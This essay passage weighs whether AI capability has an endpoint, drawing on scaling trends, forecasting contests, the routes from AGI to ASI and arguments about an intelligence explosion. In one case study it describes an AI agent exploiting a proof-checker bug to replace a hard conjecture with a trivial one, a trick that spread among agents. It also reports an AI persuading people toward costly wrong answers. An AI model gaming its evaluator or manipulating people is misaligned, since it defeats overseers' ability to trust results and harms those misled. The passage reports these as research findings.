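The most convincing evidence of an upper limit would be that the trend is close to a limit someone had derived without using the trend. Shannon's limit gave coding engineers such evidence, but the loss floor in AI pretraining can't provide it because that floor comes from the trend itself. Nobody has derived a limit for the Epoch index or for task length.

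Without such a limit, forecasters can check whether more inputs still help. Based on figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a tenfold increase has been worth roughly 14 points on the Epoch index. If growth in effective compute dropped to threefold a year, the index would rise by about 7 points a year, and a chart of the index against time would show a sharp slowdown even with no limit nearby. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year and the index rose by only 2 points, some obstacle would be reducing the gains from compute. That obstacle might still be a limit only on current methods, like the one that held back coding theory until turbo codes.

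Falling returns alone don't prove that a limit is near. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, and that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers. Limits on the research budget may be what ends a trend of this kind.

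Recent evidence on AI inputs suggests that a limit is not near. METR investigated Anthropic's internal progress and concluded that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no strong diminishing returns. With public models alone, one can argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump, but including the company's unreleased models makes the acceleration clear.

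METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, Anthropic may be getting no more progress from each unit of input than before, and its progress would slow when its budget grew more slowly.

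## What does each model predict for AI, and how have the predictions fared?

If Anthropic's progress did slow along with its budget, that wouldn't favour either model, because people who believe in an endpoint and people who don't could both say they had expected it. Evidence can favour one model only where the two make different predictions.

### Five questions

Neither model predicts much about AI without extra assumptions. For the directed-ascent model, we assume that the endpoint is something like universal AI, the agent with the highest average score over all computable environments, and that this agent is far above human ability. For the selection model, we assume that developers improve whatever users, graders and competition reward, and that these rewards differ between markets and change over time.

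| Question | Directed-ascent model | Selection model | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress stop near human level? | No | Not in general, but it can stop on tasks where nobody rewards more | Mostly |
| Is AGI a meaningful milestone? | Yes, as a rough position on one scale | Hardly, because AI passes people at different tasks in different years | No |
| Do general or specialised systems win? | General ones | Whichever suits the buyer | Only where tasks share many skills |
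| Do leading systems become alike? | Yes, wherever they start | Only while developers have similar data, customers and rivals | While those stay similar |
| What happens when tasks or rivals change? | The best system stays best, with little adjustment | Rankings can change and old gains can lose their value | No |

Two much-cited facts about today's AI therefore do little to settle whether capability has an endpoint. General language models have overtaken most specialised ones, but both the endpoint and fitness models predict this, because language tasks share many skills. Leading AI systems resemble one another, but this could be because they learn from similar data and compete for many of the same customers, rather than because they are approaching the same endpoint.

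The second and fifth rows are more useful. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, while the best systems still got easy picture questions wrong in Humanity's First Exam. That unevenness makes it hard to say when AGI arrives, as the selection model predicts. Genewein and colleagues partly avoid the problem by requiring only median human ability on most tasks, so AGI arrives when enough of the weak abilities have caught up. They expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

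The fifth row also favours the selection model so far. KataGo had been far stronger than any human for years, but it lost most of its games against attackers trained to beat it. A believer in universal AI can reply that KataGo is nowhere near the endpoint, and that systems closer to it would be harder to surprise. That may be true, but then the prediction applies only to systems nobody has built yet.

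### Going past human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time. They could keep scaling up computing power, models and data, or find methods that replace today's. Many AGI systems could work together in organisations or markets that achieve more than any member could alone. AI could also speed up AI research, producing better systems that could speed it up further.

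The group route matters because it could work even if individual systems never got past human level. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems developers can run might grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand human-level systems would become about 16 million in three years. It is unclear how many problems they could solve together. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, an advantage that copies of one model may lack.

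They also list seven frictions that could slow these routes or block them.

| Friction | How it could hold AI back | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new text | Simulation, practice and AI-generated data |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient methods |
| Methods | Large pretrained neural networks aren't enough | New approaches, perhaps found with AI's help |
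| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation | Nobody can tell which superhuman system is better | AI that writes tests and helps people judge |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

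Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, because that would require several frictions to become absolute barriers. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly into weak ASI.

Most of these frictions, such as a shortage of electricity, are unrelated to human intelligence and could stop progress at any level. Only abstraction and evaluation give human level a special role, because in both cases humans supply the environment AI learns in.

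Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction friction by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it reflecting scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test of whether an AI could produce general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

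The evaluation friction arises because training needs some way to tell better answers from worse ones. Human experts may not recognise an answer that is better than their own, and automated judges have weaknesses too. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

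Mathematics largely avoids the evaluation problem when the checker works, because a computer can verify a proof that no person could have found. The selection model therefore predicts that mathematics should be one of the first fields where AI goes far beyond people, and this is what happened. In September 2026, AI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations that appears to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

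These results rule out human ability as the upper limit in mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, since a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. Genewein and colleagues think AI's achievements so far have mostly come from exploring conceptual frameworks that people had already built.

### Are people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that many tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think chess, where machines far surpass people, is a misleading example because fast calculation matters much less in most real work. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections,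 or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, much of the error on these tasks is "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random.

This is a claim about an upper limit, which a simple scoring rule can illustrate. The rule scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% is noticeably worse but averages 0.22, only 0.01 from the limit.

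But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an obscure document would show that the chance is 95% in half of such cases and 45% in the other half. A forecaster who reads it can get an average score of about 0.15, well below the "irreducible" 0.21. Irreducible error, like the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, has an exact value only under fixed conditions.

AI is good at reading obscure documents. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that the company's system read election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week.

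The evidence changed quickly during 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

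The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting. If people were near the limit, we would see AI match the best forecasters and then stop improving. *Telling the Future* compares the tournaments to exhibition matches, and Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams of trained people with simple automated tools, who are harder to beat than individuals.

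There are still good reasons to expect AI to pull ahead. Telling the Future points to flaws that should be easy to fix, such as trouble opening some web pages. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A system that already matches the best humans despite known, fixable weaknesses probably hasn't reached the limit. If AI's lead over teams of superforecasters grows during 2027, the prediction will have failed.

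We know less about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor object that existing tests use requests that are too easy to grant, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do voluntarily. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people taking a paid quiz more often than human persuaders did, even when it steered them toward wrong answers that cost them money. This counts against the prediction, but people stood to lose only a few dollars, which is very different from handing over their savings.

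AI forecasting also provides evidence on whether specialised systems outperform general ones. The leading AI forecasters are specialised systems that startups build on top of general language models, and Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them. This lead gives modest support to Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect specialists to win, because it is short and depends on somebody else's general model.

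The value of a good forecast also depends on rivals. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The other co-founder expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon. When most traders use equally good systems, prices will already reflect the systems' forecasts, so the same forecasts will earn much less even though they are no worse. This fits the selection model's prediction for a change of rivals.

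### Was AI's output growing exponentially?

In 2017 Kevin Kelly wrote in The Technium that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. He found no evidence that intelligence, however measured, doubled at regular intervals, such as every three or ten years. He also asked why people assume the limit of intelligence is far above us, and whether humans might already be at it.

Kelly had asked Ray Kurzweil the question about growth. Kurzweil answered that intelligence rises in levels and that each new level requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so exponential inputs produce linear gains. Kelly took this as a concession, though Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029.

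Later measurements support Kurzweil's description. Each tenfold increase in effective compute has added only about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so on that scale Kelly was right that output grows much more slowly than input.

But Kelly said that no measure showed exponential growth, and one now does. In METR's data, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time doubled about eleven times between 2019 and 2025. Kelly couldn't have known this, since the data begin two years after he wrote, and he allowed that the pattern might change.

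Kelly's suggestion that humans may be at the maximum has fared worst, at least in mathematics. His argument against "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing, remains untested. He argues that many of these problems need slow experiments on living things. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the time that chemical reactions and biological processes take. Mathematics can't test this claim because it doesn't require laboratory experiments.

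### What forecasting errors tell us

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

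Todd's own forecasts were among the more optimistic about AI progress, but some were still much too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult math, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that date.

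The largest error was about open mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium problems until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

"Almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a different group, whose median forecast in early 2025 was a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of the year. That was higher than Todd later expected for the end of 2026, and close to the actual result of 40.7%. The group underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points, but was fairly close on several other benchmarks.

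Todd gives two reasons for the errors. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues use to turn capability into test scores illustrates the second mistake. AI scored 2% on FrontierMath at the start of 2025 and 40.7% at the end. If capability rose by the same amount in 2026, the formula would give a score of 96%. That forecast would have been very close to the actual score, but perhaps partly by luck. Including OpenAI's o3 raises the starting score to 24%, and the same method then gives only 60%.

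None of this shows whether AI has an endpoint. Todd and the others misjudged when AI would reach certain levels, but neither model predicts dates. A believer in universal AI could have expected it to take centuries, and a selectionist could have predicted very fast progress in mathematics because it is easy to grade. A perfect score on FrontierMath would also show only that AI had answered every question in the benchmark.

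The pattern of errors is a little more informative. Forecasts were too low for mathematics, coding and AI companies' revenue, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would improve very fast were right, but that it hasn't yet transformed everyday life. The gap between AI's progress and its wider effects is less surprising if each use of AI needs its own data, rules and customers than if a single rising ability could be applied to everything at once.

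A defender of the directed-ascent model can fairly answer that GDP measures how widely people use a technology, which always lags behind what it can do. The two camps have agreed on some near-term expectations. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out a view shared with the *AI 2027* team that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028, while AI will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

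### When AI improves AI

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His argument is about how fast machines would improve, not whether their improvement has an endpoint.

The same endpoint can take very different amounts of time to reach. Suppose it is ten doublings of capability away, roughly a thousandfold improvement, and the first doubling takes a year. All ten take two years if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten years if each takes a year, and 33 years if each takes 25% longer than the one before.

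Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on how much more research each doubling requires than the last, and how much each doubling increases the capacity to do research. Suppose each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, but the improved AI does research only twice as fast. Then each doubling takes 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, times as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research and the improved AI works three times as fast, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last, and progress accelerates.

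The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that acceleration would last. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The usual version of this claim relies on hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Thorstad quotes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

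Thorstad thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model, extrapolating from past growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, and he sees no reason for AI research to be an exception. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

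Intelligence may also grow more slowly than hardware. Hardware that doubles every two years for fifty years improves by a factor of about 33 million. Thorstad asks in what useful sense AI could have become 33 million times more intelligent in that time. Kurzweil's answer to Kelly raises the same difficulty, because if exponential inputs produce only steady gains, there is no intelligence explosion.

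Genewein and colleagues have a good reply to the argument about ideas. Sustaining Moore's law came to take about 18 times as many researchers, and training people takes years. If AI systems could do the research and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them at the same cost after about fifteen months. Research can get much harder without slowing down if the number of researchers grows that fast.

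The reply covers only the thinking part of research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly but building chips and running experiments took as long as before, research would go at most ten times faster. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge such bottlenecks and also think self-improvement could stall, for example because nobody could evaluate the new systems quickly enough.

Even a tenfold speed-up that lasted only two years would produce twenty years of progress at the old rate. Thorstad's objections are strong against growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude, but a shorter burst requires much weaker assumptions and could still change AI a great deal.

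Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI development gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins, because developers already rely heavily on AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly, and expects a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. METR measured a doubling of Anthropic's pace, but this fits either account because spending on research was also growing.

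### Did human intelligence arrive in a jump?

Some people expect a jump in AI because they think there was one in human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, points out that humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet humans have become vastly more successful. He infers that fairly small improvements in brains brought very large returns, and that improvements in AI could do the same.

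The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution began selecting for the abilities that led to human success only quite recently, and that progress was fairly steady once it did. But developers are always trying to make AI more useful, so he expects fewer surprises.

An ability can seem to come from nowhere if nothing was selecting for it before. For example, the ability to eat citrate, which appeared in Lenski's bacteria, evolved far faster when other researchers selected for it directly.

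Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human evolution provides no evidence for a sudden jump in AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies. Humans began passing some of their learning on through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, which comes to more than a billion over a twenty-year generation. Genetic change gets one update per generation, so even if only one part in 10,000 of the brain's learning survives in the culture, cultural change is over 100,000 times faster.

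The human jump therefore came from ending an enormous waste of learning. Pope sees no such waste in AI development, because companies put most of their computing power into training one large model and don't discard what it learns. Pope still thinks AI could improve suddenly if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data, but regards these as different mechanisms that we should study directly.

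Critics can answer that these exceptions are what worry them. They can also question whether AI development is so free of waste. A deployed model may work out something useful during a long task, but most of it is usually lost when the task ends. Genewein and colleagues note that software can copy memories perfectly and share experience among huge numbers of systems, which no human culture can do.

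Pope is right that we can't use the history of apes to estimate how large a jump this would cause. Companies already save some of what their models produce and train later models on it, so part of the gain has been coming gradually. To estimate the rest, researchers could let some AI systems keep what they learn on the job, make others start fresh each time, and compare how fast the two groups improve.
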